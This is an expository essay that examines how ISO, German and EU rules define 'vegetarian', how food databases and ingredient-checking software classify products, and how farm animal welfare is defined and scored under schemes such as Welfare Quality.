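In *Food labelling in the EU* (2024), the European Commission defends itself by saying that it put safety information first and that the general ban on misleading labels applies in the meantime. It adds that vegetarians "can also rely on the list of ingredients". But the German ministers' definition covers substances used at every stage of production, and their explanation is that inspectors have to rely on documents because a laboratory can't always detect these substances in the finished food. A shopper with only the packet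 is even less able to check.

The EU has moved faster to restrict the names of vegetarian products than to define "vegetarian". In March 2026, negotiators agreed to bar these products from using 31 meat terms, according to FarmingUK's *EU bans 'steak' and 'bacon' labels on vegan and vegetarian products*, though some formalities remained. The rule would determine whether a company may sell vegetarian bacon under that name, but not what makes it vegetarian.

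Under the German guidelines, "meat-free" and "plant-based" are not equivalent to "vegetarian" or "vegan". ISO's newer standard for "plant-based" has a second category that allows up to 5% ingredients from living animals, according to Protein Production Technology. Products in that category need a qualified label such as "plant-based vegetarian". A program that read any appearance of "plant-based" as "vegan" would misclassify these products.

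### Nine hard cases

The table applies ISO's ovo-lacto-vegetarian criteria and the German definition of "vegetarian" to nine foods. Where their wording settles whether a food qualifies, the two texts agree. The last column tests the Commission's advice about ingredient lists.

| Food | Verdict | Deciding point | What an EU ingredient list shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese made with calf rennet | fails | the enzyme comes from a calf's stomach | often nothing about the rennet |
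| Sweets with gelatine | fails | gelatine comes from skin and bones | gelatine |
| Beer cleared with isinglass | fails | isinglass is a processing aid from fish | nothing about the isinglass |
| Yoghurt coloured with carmine | fails | the dye comes from insects, which are animals | carmine or E 120 |
| Sugar filtered with bone char | fails | the char is a processing aid from cattle bones | sugar |
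| Oysters | fails | they belong to the animal kingdom | oysters |
| Venison from a deer hit by a car | fails | it is still a product of an animal | venison |
| Cultivated meat | probably fails | the first cells come from an animal | would probably show the animal |
| Milk protein made by microbes | passes | microbes are not animals | would probably show milk |

A vegetarian who followed the Commission's advice would avoid the gelatine, carmine, oysters and venison, but could easily end up consuming the cheese, beer and sugar.

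ISO's exceptions include "dairy products", so a program might pass every cheese without checking whether it was made with calf rennet, an enzyme from a calf's stomach. The 2020 draft had only "milk, or colostrum", but ISO widened the wording before publication. I think cheese made with calf rennet still fails, because ISO also requires each ingredient of a compound food to meet the criteria, and rennet is not itself a dairy product.

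ISO excludes "apparatus or utensils" from processing aids, which raises the question of whether bone char counts as equipment. Sugar refined with bone char should fail, although a refiner could argue that the char is part of the filter. The char is a material used to take colour out of the sugar, and the apparatus is the tank that holds it. Stirring food with a bone-handled spoon does not affect the verdict, because the spoon is a utensil.

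Both definitions depend on where a food comes from, not on how the animal died. Venison from a deer that a driver hit by accident is therefore not vegetarian. The mice killed by accident in the wheat field do not disqualify the bread, because they are not an ingredient and ISO's scope begins only after the harvest.

Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in a tank, is harder to classify because neither definition explains what "animal origin" means for a cell culture. Some producers have started from cells in fertilised hens' eggs. Both definitions allow eggs and what people make from them, so a company might claim that its chicken is an egg product. But the same argument would make roast chicken vegetarian, since every chicken comes from an egg. Even if the argument succeeded, the company would still have to show that its growth medium contained nothing from slaughtered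 animals, such as the blood serum of unborn calves that researchers have often used. According to *Απαγόρευση ονομασιών ζώων για τρόφιμα φυτικής προέλευσης*, on the Greek site reporter.gr, the EU's planned naming ban covers cultivated meat even though nobody sells it there yet. The ban would stop a company from calling the product "chicken", but it would not settle whether the product is vegetarian.

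A company can make milk protein without cows by giving a yeast or fungus a copy of a cow's gene and collecting the protein that the microbe produces. Ovo-lacto-vegetarians already accept milk protein from cows, so the definitions matter more to vegans. The German guidelines classify microorganisms as non-animal and allow them in vegan food, so the protein can qualify as vegan if the company fed the microbes nothing of animal origin. But the Vegan Society's trademark rules have in the past excluded organisms modified with animal genes. Vegetarians have generally accepted a similar product in cheese, an enzyme that microbes make from a copy of a calf gene and that many cheesemakers have used instead of calf rennet since the 1990s. The milk protein remains dangerous to someone with a milk allergy, even when microbes make it.

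### Four reasons for the same diet

People are vegetarian for different reasons, which makes the definitions harder to judge. *Vegetarian product labelling* (2021), an article from Estonia's standards body, EVS, mentions kindness to animals, health and the environment. Religion is a fourth reason, and a very important one in India. The next table shows roughly whether each reason would permit a food. The religious column uses Jain practice because religions differ on which foods they permit.

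| Food | Harm to animals | Environment | Jain practice | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg from a caged hen | no | mostly yes | no | mostly yes |
| Farmed oyster | disputed | yes | no | mostly yes |
| Venison from a deer hit by a car | yes | yes | no | as for other red meat |
| Sugar filtered with bone char | almost indifferent | almost indifferent | no | as for other sugar |
| Cheese made without calf rennet | often no | often no | usually yes | in moderation |
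| Potato | yes | yes | no | yes |

No two columns agree on every food. Under ISO's ovo-lacto-vegetarian criteria, the oyster, the venison and the sugar fail and the other three pass, which matches none of the columns.

Eggs and oysters are awkward cases for anyone who is vegetarian for the sake of animals. ISO's definition allows eggs from caged hens, which very probably suffer, but excludes oysters, which have no brain and may feel nothing. Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) persuaded many people to give up meat, has changed his mind about oysters more than once. A definition based on suffering would need a threshold for how likely an animal must be to feel pain. ISO avoids this by using membership of the animal kingdom as a proxy, which a factory can apply without judging which animals feel pain.

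The label "vegetarian" is also a poor proxy for people who avoid meat for environmental reasons. Cheese generally causes more greenhouse gas emissions than chicken, both per kilogram and per gram of protein, so someone who replaces chicken with cheese may increase her emissions. Caged hens usually need less feed per egg than free-range hens. If emissions were all that mattered, an app would do better to use emissions data than the label "vegetarian".

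The potato fails in the Jain column because pulling up a root kills the plant and harms small creatures in the soil. This religious reason is also a concern about harm, but with a much wider view of what can be harmed. Many other religious vegetarians want to avoid consuming anything from a dead animal, so even a trace that caused no harm matters to them. They have more reason to object to the bone char than someone who worries about the cow, since refiners use bones that slaughterhouses would have to get rid of anyway.

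Health gives the least support for the definitions as written. They exclude carmine and isinglass, which have little effect on heart health, but allow a diet of chips and fizzy drinks. A person who avoids meat on a doctor's advice would want to limit saturated fat or processed meat rather than ban all animal products, so she would have no health reason to refuse a soup made with chicken stock.

### Vegetarians who eat meat

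People who call themselves vegetarian often eat foods that all of these definitions exclude. In *What Do Vegetarians in the United States Eat?*, Ella Haddad and Jay Tanzman (2003) used a government survey in which interviewers asked 13,313 Americans aged six and over whether they considered themselves vegetarian and recorded what they had eaten on two separate days. Of the 334 who said yes, 214 (64%) had eaten more than a trace of meat, poultry or fish. In a 2002 poll of about 10,000 American adults for Time magazine and CNN, about 60% of the self-described vegetarians had eaten meat, poultry or seafood in the previous 24 hours.

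Some of this is probably error. Vegetarians are rare in such surveys, so even a small share of careless answers from everyone else can greatly inflate their number. If only 1% of the roughly 13,000 other people in the government survey said yes by mistake, there would be 130 false vegetarians, more than half of the 214. But two days is a short time, and some of the remaining 120 may have eaten fish on another day.

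The rest presumably meant their answer, but in different ways. Some people use "meat" for red meat only and see no conflict between being vegetarian and eating chicken or tuna, so they disagree with ISO about what "vegetarian" means. Others rarely eat meat and find "vegetarian" the nearest label, or are trying to give meat up and lapsed. They might well agree that the chicken they ate was not vegetarian. The totals do not separate these groups, so they are weak evidence of what people think the word means when applied to food.

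Setting the definition by what most self-described vegetarians eat would therefore be a mistake. On the American figures, that definition would include meat, poultry or fish, and an app using it would recommend chicken restaurants to the third who eat none of these. The same problem can arise with a single user. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted their moral advisor to help people who fall short of their own standards. But software that infers a vegetarian's principles from her past orders may treat bacon as acceptable to her because she gave in to a bacon sandwich twice last month.

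## How software decides whether a food is vegetarian

A food database has to apply its definition of "vegetarian" to a huge number of products without inspecting the food itself. One example is Open Food Facts, a public database whose data anyone may reuse. Volunteers build it by scanning barcodes and photographing labels, and an older count put it at more than 1.7 million products from 150 countries. Written definitions such as ISO 23662 cover processing aids as well as ingredients, but the software has little information beyond the words on the packet, so it uses the ingredient list as its indicator.

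### From a photograph to a verdict

The software first needs the text on the packet, so a volunteer photographs it and optical character recognition extracts the words. The packet probably also carries an address, a recipe and storage advice, so the software then has to find where the ingredient list begins and ends. According to Open Food Facts' *Ingredient detection*, a language model does this by labelling each word as part of an ingredient list or not. The developers trained the model on about 5,000 texts from packaging.

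The transcription can contain errors. In its guide *Get ingredient related analysis*, Open Food Facts tells app developers to crop the photograph to one language at a time and to let the user correct the text. It also asks them not to send in translations, because it wants to store only what was on the packet.

Next, the software splits the list into ingredients and estimates the percentage of each, as Open Food Facts' *ProductOpener::Recipes* explains. It then looks up each ingredient in an ingredient taxonomy. An entry can have a "yes", "no" or "maybe" for vegetarian and another for vegan, and an entry without its own value inherits one from its parent. If volunteers mark "fish" as not vegetarian, cod and haddock inherit the "no".

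Finally, the software combines the values into one of four results for the whole product: vegetarian, non-vegetarian, maybe vegetarian, or vegetarian status unknown. One ingredient that is certainly not vegetarian has to make the whole product non-vegetarian, and a product can be vegetarian only if every ingredient is a "yes". The developers' guide does not specify whether "maybe" or "unknown" takes priority when a list contains both a "maybe" and an ingredient the software doesn't recognise.

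The choice matters for a hypothetical cheesecake whose label reads "wheat flour, cheese, emulsifier, gelatne", where the last word is a misspelling of gelatine. The table gives sensible values for each entry, assuming the software does not try to correct the spelling.

| Ingredient | Vegetarian | Vegan | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | yes | yes | comes from a plant |
| Cheese | maybe | no | the rennet may come from a calf |
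| Emulsifier | maybe | maybe | some emulsifiers come from plants, others from eggs or animal fat |
| "Gelatne" | unknown | unknown | no entry has this name |

The cake contains cheese, so it is not vegan, whatever the last word means. For "vegetarian", the result is "maybe" under one ranking and "unknown" under the other. Neither result wrongly labels the cake vegetarian, but a shopper who sees "maybe" might write to the manufacturer about the rennet, while one who sees "unknown" might look at the packet again. Once somebody corrects the spelling, the result becomes "non-vegetarian". Ranking "unknown" above "maybe" therefore seems better, since "maybe" implies that the software has understood the whole list.

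Even a "yes" in Open Food Facts means less than it does in ISO's standard. The database counts a sweet made with hazelnuts and dark chocolate as vegetarian, although the refiner may have filtered its sugar through bone char. Open Food Facts could more cautiously mark all sugar as "maybe", but then most biscuits would also be "maybe" and the label would be of little use.

### Words with two meanings

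Inheritance saves work, but it also spreads mistakes. If someone files coconut milk under "milk", the software treats it as dairy and labels any curry made with it as non-vegan. Open Food Facts (2024) lists "Fixing coconut milks" among the November 2023 changes in its release notes, without explaining what was wrong with them. In April 2024 the developers removed a "circular parent", an entry that is its own ancestor, from the ingredients taxonomy. Software that checks one parent after another for a value could loop forever on such an entry.

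The German word *Eiweiß* means both "egg white" and "protein". Another change in November 2023 stopped the word from triggering false allergen alerts, presumably because the software had found egg in products that only contained protein. The same ambiguity would cause errors in a vegan check. A few months later, the developers changed how the software processes plant proteins in French and German.

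Other gaps exist only in some languages. By the end of November 2023, volunteers had reached the tenth batch of unrecognised Croatian ingredients, so a biscuit with a Croatian label was probably more likely to be classified as "unknown" than the same biscuit with a French label. Since May 2024, the software has also reported whether each ingredient is in the taxonomy, so an app can distinguish a missing ingredient from one that is listed but not marked for vegetarian status.

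Some faults are in the vegetarian check itself. In May 2024, a contributor opened a report titled "Fix vegetarian ingredients analysis" in Open Food Facts' *Issues*, the project's public list of bugs and requests, and the project classed it as a bug in the taxonomies. Because Open Food Facts lists its bugs publicly, anyone can correct them, though it also looks worse than a commercial app that keeps its bugs private.

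### Three other designs

Hamed Montazeri and Meike Rittmeier took a simpler approach in is-vegan, a free package that programmers can add to their own apps. Its documentation, reproduced on the *is-vegan* page of the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes a list of more than 850 non-vegan ingredients. Anything that does not match the list passes. The package tests only whether ingredients are vegan, so it rejects milk and cannot help vegetarians who drink it.

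A phrase also fails if every word in it is on the list. If one listed word were enough, "butter" would cause the package to reject cacao butter. However, requiring every word to match would let through "mechanically separated chicken", since "mechanically" is not an animal product. In February 2018 a user reported in *Issues*, the package's bug list, that the demonstration version treated this phrase as vegan.

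A second list holds "flagged" ingredients such as glycine, which can come from animals or other sources. One function in the package reports them separately. A simpler function, which returns only true or false, checks just the non-vegan list, so it would return "true" for glycine. A programmer who chooses the simpler function therefore treats doubtful ingredients as vegan, perhaps without noticing.

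The package rejects the invented cheesecake because of its cheese. If the baker replaced the cheese with tofu, the cake would pass as vegan, since "gelatne" is not on any list of animal products. A list of forbidden ingredients has to be complete, and the ingredients being checked have to be spelled correctly, because any gap can produce a false acceptance (passing an item that should fail).

*food-categorizer* sorts the foods in two US Department of Agriculture datasets into vegan, vegetarian and neither. It compares the descriptions of each food and its ingredients with fixed lists of phrases that suggest a category. Its developers call this a "naive heuristic" and warn that many foods are still in the wrong category. They don't specify what happens to a phrase that isn't on any list. This omission matters less than it would for a shopping app, because the datasets are fixed and a developer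 can check the results before releasing them.

The project has composite categories for doubtful foods. Wine, for example, should ideally go under "vegan, vegetarian or omnivorous", because some winemakers filter it with animal products and some vegans don't mind. The same category also covers foods whose descriptions omit the fact that would settle the question. The developers acknowledge that these are different reasons but find that they overlap almost perfectly in practice. Both reasons apply to wine, but only the second applies to a soup whose description omits the stock, because hardly any vegetarian would accept chicken stock. If a user tells her app that she doesn't mind how winemakers filter wine, the app should not treat the soup as acceptable too.

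The third design comes from Wageningen, a Dutch university. In *Tracing the Biological Origin of Food*, Heuer, van Leeuwen and Top (2021) built an ontology, a database of concepts and the relations between them, that labels 3,578 foods and ingredients "animal", "plant" or "unknown". They considered counting every ingredient for which people use animals as animal-based, but chose a definition they call pragmatic: an ingredient is animal-based if it consists of part of an animal or is an animal's secretion. Any other single ingredient counts as "plant" unless its origin is unclear. In their published test, salt, mineral water and carbon dioxide were all labelled "plant".

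For food additives with E numbers, the researchers used a list from volunteers at the Dutch vegan association, which grades each additive as always, potentially, rarely or never animal-based. These four grades had to be converted to three labels, so somebody had to decide whether "rarely" meant "plant" or "unknown". Heuer and colleagues note that the volunteers' website does not explain how they assigned the grades.

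The program looks for an exact match between the name on the packet and a name in the ontology. If it finds none, it returns "not available" and puts the name on a list of suggested additions. In the test, it returned "not available" for *plantaardige oliën*, Dutch for "vegetable oils", even though the name is enough to tell that the oils are vegetarian. Fixing this requires a better database. It returned "unknown" for vitamin E, which has an entry, because the vitamin's source can't be determined from its name. Resolving that requires information from the manufacturer.

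The researchers later concluded that "unknown" was not a desirable label, because only a known origin is informative for consumers. This seems wrong for a strict vegetarian, who can avoid a cake if she learns that nobody can tell where its emulsifier came from.

The published program also behaves differently from its published description. In the description, the program stops at any ingredient labelled "plant" or "animal" and treats everything inside it as having the same origin. A margarine labelled "plant" would then pass even if the packet listed milk powder among its contents. But the code continues whenever the label is not "plant" *or* not "animal", which is true of every ingredient because none has both labels. It therefore always checks the contents, and would find the milk powder. This mistake makes the program safer than its design, but changing the code to match the description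 would bring the problem back.

The next table compares the designs on the tofu version of the cake, which contains wheat flour, tofu, an emulsifier and "gelatne".

| Design | An ingredient it has no entry for | The tofu cake |
|---|---|---|
| Open Food Facts | unknown | maybe or unknown |
| is-vegan, simple function | passes | vegan |
| *food-categorizer* | not specified | depends on its phrase lists |
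| Heuer and colleagues | "not available", plus a suggested addition | a separate label for each ingredient and no overall verdict |

The Wageningen ontology labels both milk and beef "animal", so an app would need further data to find food for a vegetarian who eats cheese. The researchers suggest adding labels for particular species, but "cow" would still cover both milk and beef. Whether a food is vegetarian in the ordinary sense depends on which animal product it contains. Open Food Facts handles this better because it has separate values for vegetarian and vegan.

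Developers can also combine the designs. Questionmark (2020), the Dutch organisation that worked with the Wageningen researchers, published instructions for converting the Open Food Facts taxonomy into the linked-data format that the ontology uses, so nobody has to re-enter thousands of ingredients. But an app that copies the taxonomy also copies its mistakes, which remain until somebody updates the copy.

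### Using a language model instead

A language model does not need an exact match. It would probably recognise "gelatne" as gelatine and "mechanically separated chicken" as chicken, and it could use context to interpret *Eiweiß*. Like a list, it can't determine where an unspecified emulsifier came from, but it may guess. A developer who uses a language model should at least let it answer "maybe" and "unknown", and check how often it gives those answers when they are correct.

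A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well software identifies vegetarian ingredients. Suppose a test contains 1,000 ingredients, of which 50 are not vegetarian. A program that always answers "vegetarian" is right 95% of the time but accepts all 50 ingredients it should reject. The tester needs to report false acceptances separately from false rejections, and to include enough borderline ingredients, such as rennet and carmine, for the figures to be useful.

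The chance of an error also grows with the number of ingredients. If a model classifies each ingredient correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten ingredients of a ready meal right only about 82% of the time (0.98^10). Some mistakes won't change the verdict, because a meal that contains beef is still rejected if the model misclassifies only the thickener. But a vegetarian meal is wrongly rejected if the model classifies even one of its ingredients as non-vegetarian.

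A model that follows a dietary instruction doesn't necessarily classify food well. The browsing agents that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested could follow "choose vegan options" by picking dishes with "vegan" in the name, even if they couldn't tell whether an unlabelled dish contains egg.

### What is in the food but not on the label

Even software that reads labels perfectly depends on what manufacturers print. According to the British government's *Vegan food labelling*, a vegan label means that nobody intentionally used ingredients of animal origin, so the food may still contain some.

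Laboratories can test food for substances that its label doesn't list. Plant Based News' *Are Foods That ‘May Contain Milk’ Vegan?* mentions a 2023 investigation that found traces of animal products, mainly dairy, in almost two dozen foods labelled vegan or plant-based. R-Biopharm's *Hidden allergens* cites a German product-safety institute that tested 30 vegan foods and detected considerable amounts of allergenic material. R-Biopharm sells products for food testing, so it has a commercial reason to tell shoppers about such results.

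These findings show that contamination happens, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Two dozen contaminated products out of thirty would be much more alarming than two dozen out of a thousand. Investigators may also choose foods they expect to be contaminated, such as dark chocolate from a factory that makes milk chocolate.

Shoppers may nevertheless rely on the label. The Conversation describes a survey in which 86% of respondents bought vegan products, and the results suggest that consumers take "vegan" to mean free of animal proteins. The researchers infer from the 86% that allergic reactions to these foods may be rare, but they want a campaign to explain that "vegan" describes a diet, not a level of risk.

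Oreos, which Plant Based News gives as an example of a vegan-friendly biscuit, carry a warning that they may contain milk. Software that treats this warning as part of the ingredient list will reject the biscuits as non-vegan. Software that ignores it will accept them, which suits most vegans but could endanger someone with a milk allergy. An app can avoid both mistakes by classifying the biscuits by their ingredients and displaying the warning separately.

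Traces of milk and egg don't matter to ovo-lacto-vegetarians, so a test for meat or fish would be more relevant. A positive test for milk protein also doesn't prove that the protein came from a cow, because the test would probably react the same way to milk protein made by microbes.

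## What humane treatment means and how animal welfare is scored

As a starting definition, people treat an animal humanely when they show proper concern for its welfare. No laboratory test can establish whether a farmer has done so, and the definition leaves open what welfare is and how much concern is proper. Sandøe, Christiansen and Appleby (2003), in *Farm animal welfare*, list both among the ethical questions behind any assessment of farm animals, asking what a good animal life is and what the baseline is for morally acceptable welfare.

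Even this loose definition separates "humane" from some words that people use in its place, such as "legal", because treatment can be legal without being humane. The American law on humane slaughter, passed in 1958, generally requires slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs and sheep unable to feel pain before killing them. The Department of Agriculture does not apply the law to chickens, though this presumably makes no difference to what a chicken feels.

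Painless treatment need not be humane either. *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) describes a calf that gets enough milk from a bucket but still has a strong, frustrated urge to suck. Painful treatment can be humane, as when a vet lances an abscess out of concern for the animal. "Natural" is also a poor substitute for "humane", since parasites and foxes are natural but harm other animals.

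"Not cruel" is closer, but cruelty usually involves wanting an animal to suffer or not caring whether it does, and well-meaning people can also treat animals badly. Fraser (2003), in *Assessing animal welfare at the farm and group level*, imagines a boy who thinks his pet frog must be cold and tired, and unknowingly endangers it by tucking it into his warm, dry bed with some peppermints.

### Three accounts of a good animal life

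Fraser and colleagues begin their paper with two dog owners. One dog sees the vet regularly, eats two low-fat meals a day and walks on a leash. The other has burrs in its coat, eats generously but irregularly and has never worn a collar. Cars killed its owner's previous two dogs. Each owner feels sorry for the other's dog.

The paper describes three accounts of animal welfare from the literature. On the *biological functioning* account, an animal does well if it is healthy, grows and can reproduce. On the *feelings* account, its welfare depends on whether it suffers or enjoys itself. On the *natural living* account, an animal should live according to the nature of its species, which the philosopher Bernard Rollin calls its *telos*.

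Fraser and colleagues suggest a version of natural living in which a pig must be able to huddle when it needs to. This is better than requiring animals to perform every behaviour they are capable of, because piglets huddle when they are cold and give distress calls when isolated, and nobody should chill or isolate piglets to make them do so.

The accounts often agree, because a sick animal usually feels ill and can't do much. They disagree about the bucket-fed calf, which functions normally but feels frustrated. A pig that breathes polluted air may develop lung damage without appearing to notice, so it functions badly but may feel fine.

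Such differences have affected policy. Many farmers keep pregnant sows in stalls where they can't walk or turn round. In 1997 a scientific committee of the European Union found serious welfare problems in even the best stalls, and the EU later adopted a ban that took effect in 2013. In 2001 Australian scientists reviewed much the same literature and concluded that stalls could meet pigs' welfare requirements. The American pig industry then cited their review to defend the stalls. Fraser attributes the disagreement at least partly to different accounts of welfare. The Australians relied on growth, reproduction, injury and health, while the Europeans also counted frustration and abnormal behaviour, whether or not these made the sows ill.

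The Australian measures had the advantage that different observers would get the same results. But two scientists can agree exactly on how fast a sow grows and still disagree about whether growth is what matters. Fraser compares relying on such measures to judging bread by its protein and minerals because these are easy to measure, and concluding that mouldy bread is as good as fresh.

Two well-known checklists are meant to cover more than one account of welfare. The Five Freedoms, from the British government's advisers on farm animals, are freedom from hunger and thirst; freedom from discomfort; freedom from pain, injury and disease; freedom from fear and distress; and freedom to express normal behaviour. They are too strict if read literally, since an animal that never felt hungry would have little reason to eat. The Five Domains, which David Mellor and colleagues in New Zealand have developed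 since 1994, are nutrition, environment, health, behaviour and mental state. An assessor uses the first four as evidence about the animal's mental state, so this is mainly a feelings account. If a pasture made no difference to how a cow felt, it would add little to her welfare under the Five Domains, but it could still count under the Five Freedoms by helping her express normal behaviour.

### A free-range flock and a caged one

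The hardest case for a single account of welfare is a free-range flock whose hens forage and dustbathe outdoors but die more often than caged hens. Such flocks do exist. Weeks, Lambton and Williams (2016) pooled data on 3,851 flocks and found higher mortality in loose housing, which includes free-range, than in cages, though mortality varied widely between flocks in the same system.

The gap may not be permanent. Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso (2021) compared 6,040 indoor flocks in 16 countries. Each year of experience with aviaries was associated with a drop in mortality of roughly 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points, and in recent years hens in aviaries died no more often than hens in cages. Because these hens were kept indoors, the result does not show how mortality changes in flocks exposed to foxes and wild birds.

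In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 caged hens and 80 of 1,000 free-range hens die during the laying period. The cages look better on the functioning account, although hens that hardly move also develop weak bones, which must be weighed against the lower mortality. The free-range flock clearly does better on the natural living account.

On the feelings account, we can't say which system is better without knowing how the extra hens died and how much the survivors used the range. Thirty more hens died, and the 920 survivors had more to do. A mortality rate doesn't distinguish a hen that died in her sleep from one that other hens pecked to death. If the extra deaths were quick, it is hard to believe that they outweigh what the survivors gained, since there were about 31 survivors for each extra death. If the deaths were slow and the survivors rarely used the range, the cages could be better.

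Better data would help with some of this. Fraser notes that a good study could settle whether hens need 10 or 12 cm of trough space to eat together. But no study could determine how much freedom of movement is worth compared with protection from coccidiosis, a gut disease that hens on pasture are more likely to catch.

Many people would choose the free-range flock anyway. According to *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare* (Veissier, Jensen and colleagues, 2011), many lay people insist on near-natural conditions even when told that indoor animals would feel just as good. An app that recommended the healthiest flock to these shoppers would be using a definition of welfare they don't share.

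### Can slaughter be humane?

Some people think that all of this misses the point, because farmers raise these animals in order to kill them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Treating an animal humanely rules out doing it serious harm that nobody needs to do.
2. Killing a healthy animal does it serious harm, because it loses the good life it could have had.
3. Most people in rich countries don't need to eat meat.
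4. So farmers who raise healthy animals for slaughter to feed these people don't treat them humanely, however gentle they are.

Tom Regan defended the second premise in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), arguing that death harms an animal by taking away its future, so a painless death can be a great harm.

Jeremy Bentham denied this in 1789, arguing that animals are never the worse for being dead because they do not look ahead as we do. More recent philosophers have argued that death is a misfortune only for a being that wants to go on living because it has plans. This seems too strong. A pig that would have enjoyed next summer loses something even if it wasn't looking forward to it, and a human baby has no plans either. A more modest reply is that the pig's loss is real but smaller than a person's, because its present self has weaker ties to its future. That makes it less clear that the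 harm is "serious".

Others reply that the animal gains overall. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen argued that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because there would be hardly any pigs without it. Henry Salt answered that before a pig exists, there is no pig to benefit. Even if life is a gift, giving it does not entitle the giver to take it back, and nobody would doubt this in the case of a child.

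People who think a good life and a quick death are enough can most easily reject the first premise. They use "humane" to describe how people treat and kill an animal, and leave open whether people should kill it at all. Ordinary usage partly supports them, since an opponent of the death penalty can call one method of execution more humane than another. But "more humane" does not imply "humane", and the same opponent might say that no execution is humane.

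The argument is valid, and its third premise seems right for most people in rich countries, though not for everyone. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "humane" covers, which no farm inspection could settle. A search for humanely raised meat should return no results for someone who accepts the argument, but someone who rejects it still needs to know whether the animal died quickly. A good life on the farm isn't enough evidence of humane treatment, because many slaughterhouses stun pigs with high concentrations of carbon dioxide, which makes them gasp and try to escape before they lose consciousness.

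### How Welfare Quality scores a farm

Welfare Quality, a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2009, developed a system for scoring animal welfare. The system divides welfare into four principles and twelve criteria, which the researchers discussed with 55 groups of consumers in seven countries. The table shows some of what an assessor records for dairy cows, according to *Overall assessment of animal welfare* (Botreau, Veissier and Perny, 2009).

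| Principle | Criteria | Examples of measures for dairy cows |
|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | no prolonged hunger, no prolonged thirst | body condition, number of drinkers |
| Good housing | comfortable rest, comfortable temperature, ease of movement | dirty coats, tethering; no reliable measure for temperature |
| Good health | no injuries, no disease, no pain from procedures | lameness, breathing problems, dehorning |
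| Appropriate behaviour | social behaviour, other behaviour, good relations with people, positive emotional state | fights, access to pasture, how close a cow lets a person come |

Software turns these measures into a score from 0 to 100 for each criterion, where 50 means neither good nor bad. It combines the criterion scores into one score for each principle, then uses the four principle scores to put the farm in a class.

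For lameness, the assessor watches the cows walk. A severely lame cow counts three and a half times as much as a moderately lame one. According to Sandøe, Forkman and colleagues (2017), in *Should the Contribution of One Additional Lame Cow Depend on How Many*, a farm with 10% severely lame cows and no other lame ones scores 48, one with 20% scores 29, and one with 30% scores 21. The first tenth of the herd to go lame lowers the score by 52 points, and the third tenth by only 8. This rewards farmers who get rid of lameness almost entirely, but a farmer who cures a third of a very lame herd gains little, even though lameness hurts each cow just as much in either herd.

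Animal scientists in the project helped set the curve by scoring imaginary farms. They first gave a farm with 10% lame cows an average score of 34. They then learned that half of the real farms visited for the project had more than 12% lame cows, and the average rose to 46. The cows' pain was the same in both rounds, so the second score partly reflects how common lameness is.

Combining the criteria also means deciding whether a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. Veissier and colleagues give the example of a pig farm with 25 for injuries, 50 for disease and 75 for pain from procedures. The average is 50, but the farm's health score is only 32. The formula, called a Choquet integral, starts with the lowest score, 25. It then adds a fraction of the next 25 points, which both other criteria reach, and a smaller fraction of the 25 after that, which only one reaches. In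 an ordinary average these fractions would be two-thirds and one-third, and the farm would get 25 extra points. Here they add up to 0.28, so the farm gets 7 extra points, which brings its score to 32.

The formula also gives disease more weight than injuries, because the scientists thought it more important. The consumer groups had rejected the idea that some criteria matter more than others. The final step is closer to their view, since it applies the same limits to all four principles:

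- *Excellent*: more than 55 on every principle and more than 80 on at least two.
- *Enhanced*: more than 20 on every principle and more than 55 on at least two.
- *Acceptable*: more than 10 on every principle and more than 20 on at least three.
- *Not classified*: everything else.

### Two farms and four scores

Here are two invented farms.

| | Farm A | Farm B |
|---|---|---|
| Principle scores | 90, 90, 90, 15 | 60, 60, 60, 60 |
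| Average | 71.25 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 15 | 60 |
| Welfare Quality class | Acceptable | Enhanced |

Farm A has the better average score, but Farm B has the better lowest score, so the two assessors could agree about every cow on both farms and still disagree about which farm is better.

The average treats points as interchangeable, so plenty of good food can make up for a miserable social life. This is reasonable for small differences but much less so for severe ones, because an animal in constant pain probably gets little out of soft bedding. Using only the lowest score also gives bad results. It would rank a farm with 16 on all four principles above Farm A, which is far better on three and one point worse on the other.

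Welfare Quality's limits avoid both results. Farm B ranks above Farm A, and the farm with four scores of 16 is not classified. But a five-point tolerance for measurement error would raise Farm A to Enhanced as well, because a score of 15 would count as 20.

A farm's category also depends on which rule the project chose. Botreau and colleagues tested five rules on 69 dairy farms in Austria, Germany and Italy. Farm B would be Enhanced under all five, while Farm A would be Acceptable under three and not classified under two. The strictest rule, which required a farm to reach the limit on every principle, left 51% of the real farms unclassified. The rule they adopted left 14% unclassified. They preferred it partly because it matched observers' general impressions better, and partly because it separated the farms into more useful groups. Those reasons had little to do with the cows' welfare, although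 a label that almost no farm can earn doesn't help shoppers much.

Welfare Quality gives Farm A the same class whether its 15 is for behaviour or for health, but the difference would also matter to people who favour different accounts of welfare. If the 15 is for behaviour, the farm could be a clean, barren building full of healthy animals, and someone with a functioning account might prefer it to Farm B. If it is for health, the same person would probably reject Farm A.

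Principle scores also don't show how problems are distributed among the animals. Veissier and colleagues imagine two farms with two animals each. On the first farm, one animal is injured and the other is unhappy. On the second, one animal is both injured and unhappy, and the other is fine. The farms score the same on each criterion, but many people would think the second is worse because one animal has both problems.

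Sandøe and colleagues tested whether the scheme prevents good scores from hiding serious problems. They assessed 44 Danish dairy farms and asked welfare experts in six countries how acceptable different amounts of lameness were. An average expert would almost certainly call the amount of lameness on 16 of the farms clearly unacceptable. Only one of the 44 farms was not classified, and half were rated Enhanced. On seven farms, 40 to 70% of the cows were mildly lame and another 5 to 15% were severely lame, yet five of these farms were rated Enhanced.

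We should expect some difference, because the experts were judging lameness alone, while the classes cover all aspects of welfare. But the project intended its method to limit this kind of compensation, and the method did not do so here. Sandøe and colleagues point out that experts on welfare are not necessarily experts on what is acceptable, though that objection applies equally to the experts who designed the scores.

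Fixed limits can also direct a farmer's effort to the wrong place. Botreau and colleagues describe a farm that scores 35 for feeding, 55 for housing, 20 for health and 50 for behaviour. Raising behaviour from 50 to 55 would move the farm up a class, but raising health from 20 to 54 would not, even though it would help the animals a great deal.

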